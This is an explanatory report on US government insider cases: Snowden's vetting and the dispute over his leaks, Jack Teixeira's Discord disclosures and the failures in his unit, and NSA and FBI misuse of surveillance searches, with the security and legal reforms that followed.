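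A contractor completed a periodic reinvestigation of Snowden in May 2011 and found nothing derogatory. Counterintelligence officials who reviewed it after the leaks called it incomplete. The investigators had not verified his CIA employment, spoken to his supervisors there, or independently checked his account of an earlier security violation. Their only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend. He then took two polygraph tests for the Hawaii job. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

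Because of these failures, the NSA knew less about Snowden than it could have, but knowing more might not have led it to keep him out. The committee says it is unclear whether the NSA would have treated him differently in 2009 if it had seen the entry. Most public information about his CIA record concerns quarrels with managers, which are common among people who never leak anything.

The committee makes a similar argument about motive. In June 2012 Snowden installed a software patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites. When a manager wrote a sarcastic email about it, Snowden copied a senior executive into his reply and received a reprimand. He apologized within days, and began his bulk downloads less than three weeks later. The timing makes a grievance a plausible motive, but it proves little about why he took the files.

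### How much he took, and how much harm it did

The House committee says that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million classified documents from NSANet and JWICS. That figure is probably an estimate of what he could have taken. Gellman's Century Foundation article quotes Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" every document he could reach. It also quotes Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, who said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and "may have downloaded". Officials told the Los Angeles Times in February 2014 that he had gained access to as many as 1.7 million documents, but it was still unclear how many he had copied.

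By August 2016 news organizations had published or referred to fewer than about 1,500 documents, less than a tenth of one percent of the committee's total. The committee argues that the vast majority of the files had nothing to do with individual privacy and described military, defense and intelligence programs. Even if its total is too high, much of what Snowden collected was probably unrelated to the surveillance he objected to, because he downloaded files in bulk.

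The damage estimates depend on who has the files. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to estimate the maximum possible harm. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset, mainly the files that journalists had used. The committee says that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage and would eventually spend billions, and that some disclosures led to the loss of intelligence sources that had saved American lives. Most of its examples are redacted. Gellman accepts that the leaks did some harm but believes they did more good. He points out that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies encrypted the links between their data centers after he and a colleague reported that the NSA was breaking into those links. He asks whether the NSA's loss of that access counts as damage, since the agency can still use legal process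 to request data from the companies.

### Whether Snowden was a whistleblower

Under the law that applied to Snowden, someone who gives classified evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or Congress can qualify as a whistleblower, but someone who gives it to the press does not. The House Intelligence Committee therefore concluded that Snowden was not a whistleblower. In 2006 he had complained to the CIA's inspector general about his managers, though he soon withdrew the complaint. But the committee found no evidence that he ever raised concerns about the legality or morality of surveillance with any oversight official.

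Snowden, by contrast, told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported "clearly problematic programs" to more than ten officials, and that as a contractor he had no protection from retaliation. There is little documentary evidence of these reports. In April 2013 he emailed the NSA's lawyers to ask whether a training slide was right to rank presidential executive orders equally with laws passed by Congress. A lawyer replied that an executive order cannot override a statute. VICE News, which obtained more than 800 pages of internal NSA records through a lawsuit, found that officials argued in 2014 over whether to publish this exchange. Robert Litt, the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, at first doubted that it would "necessarily prove him a liar", but soon changed his mind.

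The records also show that the NSA's public account was incomplete, contrary to the agency's claim. A senior official apologized to the agency's director for not telling him about all of Snowden's contacts with oversight staff, including a conversation in person. Some co-workers recalled discussing privacy and the Constitution with Snowden. But nobody reported that he had complained about a particular NSA program, and by April 2013 he had already contacted two journalists. The records therefore don't support Snowden's claim that he reported the programs.

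Snowden has said that his "breaking point" was Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013, but the bulk downloads began eight months earlier, and he tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012. The testimony may have hardened his decision, but he had already taken the main steps toward leaking.

The committee's attacks on Snowden's character are less well supported. A three-page summary of its review, released in September 2016, called him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and gave six examples. Gellman replied in his Century Foundation article that four were false and a fifth was hard to believe. One example was the committee's claim that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency degree. Gellman wrote that he had seen Maryland's record of the test, which Snowden passed in May 2004, and gave the diploma number. Gellman agreed that Snowden had lied to his supervisor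 about the medical leave. He also acknowledged having a stake in the dispute, because his articles were among the disclosures the committee condemned and he was writing a book about Snowden.

The committee released the full review that December. The Intercept, whose co-founders Greenwald and Laura Poitras had also received the files, noted that the review contained contrary evidence that the summary had left out. In a footnote, the committee acknowledged that an associate of Snowden's had described school records showing that he passed the test, but in the summary it said without qualification that he never got the degree. The Intercept also reported that Snowden denied being in contact with Russian intelligence. The committee's public evidence of cooperation was a Russian official's remark to NPR, and Snowden said the broadcast had cut the official off before he could add that he was speculating.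 The rest of the committee's evidence on this is classified.

The two sides also disagree about whether Snowden would have been protected from reprisals if he had complained lawfully. The committee says the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 let contractors take complaints to Congress. It concedes that the act does not explicitly forbid reprisals, but says a Defense Department regulation did. Gellman cites a *Washington Post* examination that found the claim of protection largely incorrect. Congress later strengthened a separate law that protects defense contractors who report wrongdoing, but from July 2013 that law excluded contractors who worked for intelligence agencies.

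A ruling on the phone records program also complicates the committee's argument. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Moalin* (2020), a California case about four Somali immigrants. A jury had convicted them in February 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a militant group that the United States lists as a terrorist organization. Months later, Snowden's files revealed that the NSA had been collecting the numbers, times and durations of millions of Americans' calls, though not the conversations. Officials defended the program by saying it had led them to one of the four men, Basaaly Moalin.

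The statute required the government to show, before collecting records, that they were relevant to a particular authorized investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could find the important calls only by searching the whole collection. The judges rejected this argument and held that the program had violated the statute. They said it might also have violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but did not decide that question. They upheld the convictions because the classified record showed that the phone data had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that this record was inconsistent with the impression officials had given of the program's importance. *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules* (Hanna, 2020) explains that another appeals court had already rejected the government's view of relevance, and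 that Congress had largely ended the program with the USA Freedom Act.

The ruling supports Snowden's claim that the NSA was doing something illegal, though it concerns only one of the programs he disclosed and does not make him a whistleblower in law. An internal complaint might have failed, because an inspector general who investigated it would have found that a secret court had approved the phone records program in a series of classified orders. The men in the Moalin case could challenge the program only because it had become public. These points help to justify disclosing the phone records program, but they do much less to justify copying the many files that had nothing to do with it.

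### The two-person rule

The NSA responded with about 40 security measures that it called Secure-the-Net. The best known was a two-person rule, which requires a second person to be present or give approval before an administrator takes certain sensitive actions, such as copying data to removable media or entering a server room. The House committee told the NSA to adopt such a rule for its most powerful administrators. It believed that two-person control of removable media and a few other simple changes would have greatly reduced what Snowden could take, or stopped him altogether.

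The argument for a two-person rule is strongest for removable media, because the second person would have seen that files were leaving the network. For routine work on the servers, that person would have faced the same problem as the colleague who asked about Snowden's drive, since the transfers matched Snowden's duties. The rule also depends on the second person being willing to refuse. The civilian who lent Snowden his certificate was in effect a second person, and he helped Snowden get around a restriction he knew about.

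Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check the NSA's progress. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (August 29, 2016), covers seven measures the auditors considered especially important. They visited sites in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina, but not the one in Hawaii where Snowden had worked.

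| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| New model with tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count of systems administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partly done; did not cover all high-risk users |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done |
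| Fewer privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not done; the number rose |

The NSA told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found little to support some of these claims. Before the leaks, the agency did not know how many people held privileged access. It had tracked them on a spreadsheet it no longer had, and its list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted. After the leaks, it revoked these powers from many users and made them reapply with a justification. This gave the NSA its first dependable count, but it reported the result as a reduction, and the number of users with these powers then grew.

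NSA managers replied that they had acted urgently after June 2013 and that no set of measures could eliminate the risk. The auditors accepted both points but still thought the agency should have planned the work and measured the results. The managers also wrote that the intelligence agencies' shift from "need to know" toward "need to share" had changed how their systems had to work, so they were trying to restrict administrators on networks that other policies required them to open up.

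Engadget's *NSA has yet to fix security holes that helped Snowden leaks* reported that, as of March 2018, the NSA had still not correctly implemented two-person access to data centers, according to its inspector general. The NSA (2018) said it agreed with all the inspector general's recommendations. In July 2019, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general was still finding data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls.

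## Jack Teixeira: a technician who read intelligence he did not need

Jack Teixeira was a more junior technician than Snowden, and his job, unlike Manning's, involved no analysis. He fixed computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. From early 2022 he posted classified intelligence, including reports on the war in Ukraine, to acquaintances on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. News organizations began reporting the leak around April 6, 2023, and FBI agents arrested Teixeira, then 21, a week later.

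The main public account of how Teixeira's unit handled him is the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information*, released in December 2023. The investigators left his motives and the leak itself to the Justice Department, so most details about what he posted come from prosecutors.

### Why a repair job opened JWICS

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019. On June 29, 2021, when he was 19, officials approved him for Top Secret information and SCI, and that October he began federal duty in the wing's Intelligence Support Squadron. His main task was to maintain and troubleshoot other people's classified workstations, according to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. He had a JWICS account because he needed access to the networks he maintained, and that account also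 let him open the intelligence that agencies post there.

The Air Force Inspector General found that technicians must be able to get into a system to maintain it, but "do not require access to intelligence content or products". The finding applies to every technician in the squadron, including those who never misused their accounts. In principle, an administrator could have given them accounts that opened a workstation's settings and a few test pages but not the intelligence reports. This would have caused some inconvenience, because a technician may have to open a report to find out why it will not load for an analyst. But the technician needs only that report, and only until the repair is done, whereas Teixeira ran hundreds of keyword searches.

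On July 28, 2021, Teixeira signed a user agreement that barred him from opening or researching any file "not required to perform my job". Prosecutors attached it to the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), along with a second agreement for users at Otis. Under the second agreement, each user was responsible for protecting the information on the systems they could log in to, which held information up to Top Secret and SCI. Need-to-know was therefore a written rule at Otis, but the unit relied on users to apply it to themselves.

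### From typed paragraphs to photographs

The FBI assessed in 2023 that Teixeira began posting classified information as early as February 2022, though prosecutors later put the start around January 2022. At first he typed out paragraphs, but around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents with Top Secret markings. He reportedly worried that someone would catch him transcribing at work, so he took documents home and photographed them there.

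Teixeira invited other users to ask for information they wanted to see. *Accused Air National Guard leaker had documented history of mishandling classified info* (Hauptman, 2023) quotes chat logs from November 2022 in which he boasted that he was "on JWICS weekly" and said that knowing more than almost anyone else was "cool". In December he wrote that he was breaking many of the rules on unauthorized disclosure.

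After the arrest, investigators used government records of his activity to reconstruct much of what he had read. Between February 2022 and April 2023 he viewed hundreds of classified documents, and many of his searches concerned the war in Ukraine. In July 2022 he also used his government computer to search for the Ruby Ridge siege of 1992 and for mass shootings in Las Vegas, Buffalo and Uvalde. The U.S. government told the court that these searches were unrelated to his job, and noted press reports that he believed officials had known of the attacks in advance.

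Hundreds of documents in fourteen months is at most two or three a day, which would be unremarkable for an analyst. An alarm based on volume alone would probably have missed Teixeira, as it missed Snowden. But comparing his activity with his role could have worked much better than it did for Snowden, whose job involved moving files in bulk. A technician who maintains workstations should hardly ever need to search for intelligence about a foreign war, so even a few dozen such searches would have been reason to question him.

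### Four incidents in six months

Colleagues noticed what Teixeira was reading without an alarm alerting them. The Air Force Inspector General counted four incidents that some members of the unit knew about.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | A supervisor learned of it, but nobody made a written record |
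| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to stop taking notes and to stop research he had no need for; wrote a memo |
| October 25, 2022 | At an intelligence briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer some himself | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote a second memo |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence on JWICS again | Wrote a third memo; after a discussion in the squadron, security officials received a much weaker version of the concerns |

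Prosecutors filed memos about Teixeira's conduct in court in May 2023. *Air Force Superiors Warned Alleged Pentagon Leaker Multiple Times Before Arrest* (Novelly, 2023) reports that a staff sergeant saw him put a note in his pocket in September 2022. A colleague told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did. In October, leaders at an intelligence briefing asked him about the classification of the information he was citing. He replied that it was classified but also available from public sources. The people present had good reason to doubt this, and since he was a technician who could answer questions at the briefing, he had evidently been reading a lot of intelligence.

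His superiors responded to the October incident by telling him to focus on his job and offering him a different one. Reuters, in *US military leak suspect got offer to bolster intelligence skills*, described the offer as training to become an entry-level "fusion analyst", who judges the value and implications of gathered intelligence. The job would have given him a legitimate reason to read some of this material, but he declined. The offer suggests that his superiors thought he was keenly interested in intelligence, and the Air Force found no evidence that they knew he was leaking. People turn down transfers for many reasons, but his refusal should have made his superiors wonder why he kept reading intelligence if he did not want a job that involved it.

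Teixeira had been posting for about five months by the first incident, so no response to these warnings could have prevented the leak. The inspector general estimated that proper reporting might have ended it several months earlier. He began posting photographs only around January 2023, so if security officials had suspended his access in September or October 2022, they might have stopped him before he posted any.

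### The "know your why" briefings

Teixeira was at the October briefing because his squadron's leaders encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings. The slogan was "know your why", and the aim was to help technicians understand why the networks they maintained were important. The Air Force Inspector General's *Directed Inspection on 102 ISRG, Otis ANGB MA* (2023), which covers a visit to the unit that May, describes the relationship between the technicians and the intelligence staff as somewhat distant. Leaders hoped the briefings would bring the two groups closer.

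A few members of the group had been uneasy about whether the briefings were consistent with need-to-know, but squadron leaders had justified the briefings. The inspector general later called the practice improper because it gave technicians classified information beyond what they needed to understand the mission. Leaders could have explained the mission with a short account of what the unit did and what happened when a network failed.

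The briefings also made Teixeira's reading harder to challenge. A technician who attended weekly Top Secret briefings about a war could plausibly say he was following up on something he had heard. Colleagues who saw him on an intelligence website had to decide how much interest was too much. If the technicians had received no intelligence, any sign that Teixeira was reading it would have been out of place.

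### Access taken for permission

Some staff thought no challenge was necessary. They told investigators that anyone with a Top Secret and SCI clearance and an account on classified systems was approved to view anything on JWICS. They were wrong, but the mistake was easy to make because the network did not block the files and the unit had no good way to check which information each person needed.

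The Air Force Inspector General's staff held group discussions with 199 members of the wing and a related unit. Participants described treating a familiar face on the operations floor as proof of both clearance and need-to-know. The technicians worked on that floor near the intelligence staff, with no permanent barrier between them, so people could read each other's screens. Some left their computers unlocked and asked a neighbor to watch them. Many had worked together for years and described the unit as a family. Participants suggested a visible marker of each person's current access, because they tended to assume that someone who had once needed certain information still did.

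An office outside the base issued the digital certificates that opened restricted sites on SIPRNet and JWICS. Its staff did not confirm requests with the agency concerned and could not keep up with job changes. Members of the unit mentioned unnecessary certificates as one of the gaps in security. It is unclear whether Teixeira used one to read intelligence. But under this arrangement, having access even to restricted sites did not reliably mean that a user needed it for their current work.

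The Air Force Inspector General partly blamed the rules for confusion about need-to-know. Most guidance, like Executive Order 12968, leaves whoever hands over information to decide whether the recipient needs it, but no one hands it over when a user searches a network. Some newer standards therefore also require users to acquire only information essential to their duties, but few security rules included this requirement. Teixeira had less excuse than most because his user agreement did include it, and his superiors had twice ordered him to stop.

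### Why the warnings stayed in the squadron

The three memos were memorandums for record, an informal way to note an event. Unit leaders regarded such a memo as a serious warning, but many members thought it was a "slap on the wrist", and the inspectors could not tell who received or kept the memos. Leaders reserved formal letters of counseling for blatant or repeated violations, because a letter could harm an airman's chances of promotion. By January 2023 Teixeira's violations were plainly repeated, so a third memo was too mild even by the unit's own custom.

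Teixeira's legal status may have encouraged supervisors to handle his conduct informally. Guard members can serve under state or federal authority, and he was on federal duty, so his commanders had to coordinate formal discipline with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Witnesses said this caused delays, and the inspector general thought frontline supervisors might give spoken warnings or write memos to avoid the process.

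A memo to Teixeira's file did not alert the security office, which could restrict his access. The rules required staff to report any possible compromise of sensitive compartmented information to the proper security official. Other instructions let people report some incidents to a supervisor instead, and some members of the wing thought telling a supervisor was always enough. This may explain why colleagues who saw Teixeira reading intelligence told only his supervisor.

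The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people in Teixeira's unit understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do it, fearing that security officials might "overreact". A report would probably have led to restrictions on his access to the building and its networks, and to a further inquiry. Officials can suspend access while they check the facts and restore it afterward, though this could have seemed harsh to a supervisor who thought the young airman was merely too curious. The supervisors had no means of checking for themselves what he did with the information. Jason Kikta, a former Marine officer who had served at US Cyber Command, told KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, that Teixeira "should have been cut off at the second incident".

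When more senior squadron leaders discussed the January incident, they knew of three of the four incidents. Security officials then received neither the memos nor an accurate account of what had happened, and took no further action. The Air Force's Counter-Insider Threat Hub combined computer monitoring with personnel, police and medical records, much as the standards issued after Manning's case required. A report from Otis would have had to pass through two other security offices to reach the hub. Nobody sent the hub the memos, which it could have compared with Teixeira's searches.

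### Nights with an unmonitored printer

Teixeira worked on a three-person crew. On nights without an intelligence mission, the crew had the secure facility to itself. Its main jobs then were to make sure the heating and air conditioning worked and to answer the phones. Maintenance inspections sometimes left one person alone for hours in another part of the building, where classified material was stored in the open. The base had no full-time security officer on the overnight shift.

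The unit had no rules for printed intelligence and no controls to track who printed what. The inspector general concluded that anyone on the night shift could have used JWICS and printed large quantities without detection. Some members remembered random checks of bags and pockets, but others could not recall any recent ones. The limits the Pentagon placed on discs after Manning's arrest did not prevent people from carrying out paper.

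After the leak, members of the unit suggested restricting which accounts could print, having two people track each printed document, and banning opaque bags from the operations floor. These measures are inexpensive and would have interfered little with the work of people who needed the intelligence. They would have made it much harder for Teixeira to remove the documents he photographed, though he could still have memorized a report and typed it out at home.

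Earlier inspections had missed most of this. Inspectors from Air Combat Command, the unit's parent organization, found no information-security concerns in October 2021. An investigation of another security incident in February 2022 did not look into wider problems. The wing's own inspector general identified information security as a significant deficiency only in February 2023, about a year after the leak began.

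### What the background investigators knew

Investigators had found some negative information about Teixeira before he received his clearance. Officials weighed it under the whole-person concept and approved him. They notified his wing of the result but, as was normal practice, did not pass on the details. The Air Force Inspector General did not say what the information was. Prosecutors later said that his high school suspended him in March 2018 after a classmate heard him make racial threats and talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school. Teixeira said he had been referring to a video game, but other students disputed this.

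Local police refused him a firearms card that year because of the remarks. When he applied again in 2020, he cited his position of trust in the US government as a reason to trust him with a gun. This was a poor argument because his enlistment gave the police little new evidence about his character, and he was asking them to rely on another institution's judgment instead of their own.

The inspector general thought that the unit might have acted sooner in 2022 if it had known what the investigators found, and that Teixeira could have been a candidate for enhanced monitoring. Telling supervisors everything would have drawbacks, since background files contain private facts about health, money and family that officials have already considered. A notice that an airman needed closer monitoring, without the details, would have avoided most of these drawbacks. It might also have made the three supervisors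 less willing to treat the incidents as an internal matter.

### Discipline and sentence

Beginning September 7, 2023, Air National Guard leaders disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. The Air Force announced in *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* that it had relieved Colonel Sean Riley of command of the wing. It also took administrative action against the commander of the intelligence group and permanently removed two other commanders it had already suspended.

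Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of willfully retaining and transmitting national defense information. The charges did not include computer fraud for his searches. In November 2024 Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release. She told him it was "truly unfortunate" that the people around him had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

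The Air Force court-martialed him separately in March 2025. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and admitted destroying devices with a hammer, as The Journal reported in *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice, attacks Biden*. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders. He received a dishonorable discharge and no further time in custody.

Teixeira said in court that his punishment was worth it if he had saved one life in a "money-grabbing war", CBS News reported. His lawyers had argued in 2023 that he never meant the information to spread beyond a private group. Neither claim fits well with whistleblowing. Someone who wanted to change the course of a war would have had little reason to keep his evidence in a private chat group, and his 2022 messages are mostly about how much he knew. Prosecutors said he wanted to impress his friends, and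 the chat logs support that.

### Whether the reforms took hold

In June 2023 General Daniel Hokanson, the head of the National Guard, said that investigators had so far found no systemic problem with who had access to the most sensitive secrets (Shane, 2023, *Intel leaks 'will never happen again,' vows top National Guard officer*). But that August the inspector general traced some of the confusion at Otis to Defense Department and Air Force rules that applied far beyond that base.

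Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had already ordered changes at the end of June, after a 45-day review of security across the department (Clark, 2023, *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department had to list all its secure facilities in a central system, ban personal electronic devices from them, and appoint officers to control Top Secret material. The device ban would not have stopped Teixeira from photographing documents at home, but officers who tracked printed documents might have noticed that some were missing.

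Two other measures were more relevant to Teixeira's case. Austin ordered a new joint office to oversee the monitoring of users on military networks, and gave officials until August 28, 2023, to begin a phased effort to manage access to classified data, DefenseScoop reported. The effort was meant to improve need-to-know procedures. A writer for ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, was skeptical of the new office and compared it to the National Insider Threat Task Force of 2011.

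The Air Force announced its own reforms in December 2023, including stronger enforcement of need-to-know for paper and electronic files, clearer duties to report worrying behavior, and better transfer of security records when people changed assignments. As Defense One reported in *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations*, the service stressed that a clearance level and need-to-know are "two fundamentally distinct concepts". The announcement did not specify how a network would enforce the difference.

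After Teixeira's arrest, the Air Force suspended the mission of the intelligence group at Otis. It allowed the group to resume work on June 1, 2024, after a new inspection and two weeks of observation by a team from another wing, according to the Associated Press' *Air National Guard unit that was suspended after classified documents leak*. The wing had also reorganized to improve oversight. In *102nd Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Group Returns to Mission* (2024), the Massachusetts National Guard reported that the visiting team had called the unit's performance exemplary, and blamed the leak on "a failure in integrity of one person".

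The assessment is encouraging, but people usually follow the rules when they know inspectors are watching, so it is weaker evidence of how they will behave on a quiet night shift two years later. The October 2021 inspection found no problems, and Teixeira began posting a few months later, which is a reason not to put too much weight on this assessment.

Evidence about the rest of the Defense Department is indirect. MeriTalk reported that GAO auditors examined how adversaries could exploit public information about the military and found that eight of ten Defense Department organizations had not done required assessments in areas that included insider threats. GAO also recommended a review of whether security training, including training on insider threats, covered these risks, and that recommendation remained open.

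Progress on background checks was also slow. In 2026 GAO told the Defense Department to bring its schedule for a new background-investigation computer system into line with best practices. The government's wider vetting reform, including the continuous checks that Austin wanted to share more readily within the military, depends on that system. The same year, ExecutiveGov reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had implemented only one of the 14 recommendations GAO had prioritized in May 2025.

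The reform most relevant to Teixeira's case is limiting technicians on JWICS to the intelligence they need for their work. No public audit through 2026 appears to have checked whether they can still open other intelligence.

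## NSA and FBI staff who searched surveillance data without a valid purpose

Teixeira leaked what he found, but some NSA and FBI employees have misused surveillance databases without leaking anything. Because these databases hold private calls and messages, a search can invade someone's privacy even if the results are never shared.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

Three months after the first articles based on Snowden's files, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) answered a question from Senator Charles Grassley about deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance powers. The reply described twelve confirmed cases since January 2003. Investigators had two more cases open and were reviewing another allegation.

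At least seven of the twelve cases concerned a spouse or a current or former partner. One employee found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and set the system to collect its calls, which captured her husband's voice. A man posted abroad listened to calls on nine numbers used by foreign women between about 1998 and 2003. Another employee said she made a habit of entering the numbers of foreigners she met socially, to make sure they were not "shady characters". One service member looked up a country's telephone numbers to help him learn its language.

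Five cases were discovered through the person's own account or a polygraph examination, and four through audits of searches. A complaint exposed the man who listened to the women's calls, after one of his lovers told a colleague what she suspected. The NSA's compliance office reported another case, and the inspector general did not explain how the last one was discovered.

Audits could catch misuse quickly. On his first day with access, a service member searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and reviewers found the searches four days later. But an employee who looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 did not admit it until 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph. Because so many of the cases depended on a confession, the true number could be much higher than the twelve known cases.

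The 2004 case also shows the limits of an automatic control that could check whose number was entered but not why. The employee had also entered his home number, and the system blocked that search because the number belonged to an American. It returned the records for his girlfriend, who was foreign.

Seven of the twelve people resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. The other five received penalties ranging from a written reprimand to a loss of rank with half pay for two months. Officials referred at least six cases to the Justice Department, but the inspector general's letter mentions no prosecutions.

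### What the FBI may search, and for what purpose

The NSA cases were few, and most of the searches were plainly personal. The FBI's problem was much larger and involved many employees who apparently thought their searches were part of their work.

Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually works in secret, reviews the program's rules each year. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), officials estimated the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823.

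The agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect messages between Americans and targets. Employees can search the stored data for an American's name, phone number or email address. The fullest account of how the FBI has used these searches is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered.

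The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024. Trained agents, analysts and support staff may search it, and most or all field offices have people who do. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people ran searches in the year to April 2025. Each search must meet a legal standard with three parts:

- Purpose: the person must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence.
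- Justification: the person must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find it.
- Design: the search terms must not bring back other information unnecessarily.

This standard in effect applies need-to-know to every search, and the facts that matter concern the person whose name the employee types.

### Searches for protesters, donors and members of Congress

Starting around 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division found a growing number of improper searches. They attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Some employees were vetting whole groups of people for anything suspicious, without specific facts about each person. A batch tool made this worse because it let users search many names under a single reason, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

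In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It found "a serious risk of unwarranted intrusion" into many Americans' private communications. The court noted that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required employees to record why they searched for information about an American, while the FBI did not.

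The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 Justice Department lawyers found that FBI employees had searched for:

- people arrested in connection with civil unrest and protests in the summer of 2020
- people suspected of involvement in the breach of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- members of Congress

An employee might have had a good reason to investigate some of these people, such as a person suspected of storming the Capitol. But the employees had no specific facts suggesting that the Section 702 data would contain foreign intelligence about these people or evidence of a crime, which the FBI could also search for at the time.

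Other employees searched the data by accident. One FBI system searched many databases at once and included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI had chosen this default so that nobody would overlook a threat, much as agencies had widened access to other intelligence after 2001. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's problems "substantial and persistent" and its reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient".

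### How the FBI built questions into the search

The simplest change reversed the default, so that since the summer of 2021 a search has excluded Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it. The FBI also added a reminder for users who leave the data out, in case they meant to search it. The new default prevents accidental searches of the data, but it doesn't stop a user from deliberately searching for someone they have no valid reason to look up.

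The FBI revised its requirement for a written reason twice. In 2019 it began hiding the contents of results about an American until the user gave a reason, but users could pick one from a menu. The court doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts, so in the fall of 2021 the FBI made users type their own explanation. Some users found ways to read the results without entering one. Since September 2023, users have had to type their explanation before the search runs.

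From June 2021, an FBI attorney had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023, every batch. Justice Department lawyers had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches run between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, they have found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard. Employees also run far fewer batches, with 51 approved in the spring of 2022 and five in the spring of 2025.

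Since March 2022, FBI employees have needed approval from the deputy director and a senior attorney to search the data for public officials, candidates, political organizations or journalists. Searches for religious organizations and their leaders need an attorney's approval. Paul Abbate, deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he considered whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way, and that he had refused several requests. Some requests were pending for weeks or months. The FBI doesn't record the requests it refuses, so it is hard to judge how strict this review is.

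Congress wrote most of these rules into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act also requires a supervisor or attorney to approve every search for an American in advance, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The FBI has so far accepted approval only from attorneys. With narrow exceptions, the act bans searches whose only purpose is to find evidence of a crime.

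Attorneys give this approval outside the search system. The employee sends the attorney a form, then types the attorney's name and the approval date into the search screen. The FBI's main system is too old to incorporate the forms, so it cannot verify what the employee typed, and auditors compare the search with the form afterward. In the act's first year, employees ran 49 searches without the required approval, 23 of them in the first two months.

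The checks also rely on users to label correctly whether a search concerns an American or a foreigner. Before the 2023 change, one employee labeled an American as foreign to read the results without writing a reason. That search met the legal standard, but the FBI found the employee negligent. Under rules from June 2023, negligent employees lose access until they complete more training, and they can lose it altogether if they are repeatedly negligent. By November 2024, the FBI had judged more than 800 matters and found negligence in six. It had referred one other employee for investigation of suspected deliberate or reckless misconduct in searches for journalists.

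### Fewer searches and fewer violations

The number of searches for Americans fell steeply. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reproduced the counts through 2024 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2025 count comes from a letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The last column shows what share of the searches reviewed by Justice Department lawyers failed the legal standard.

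| Twelve months to November | Searches for Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | – |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | About 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | About 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

After the 2024 act, the lawyers reviewed every search the FBI had labeled as concerning an American. Of 9,089 such searches in the first year, 127 broke some rule, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Only 68 failed the legal standard itself. In 37 of these, the user mistyped a search term, and in 13 the user searched more broadly than the design rule allowed. The remaining 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search, which was the failure that had most worried the court. In 2026 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, gave a similar rate of 98.5 percent,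 as Reason (2026) reported.

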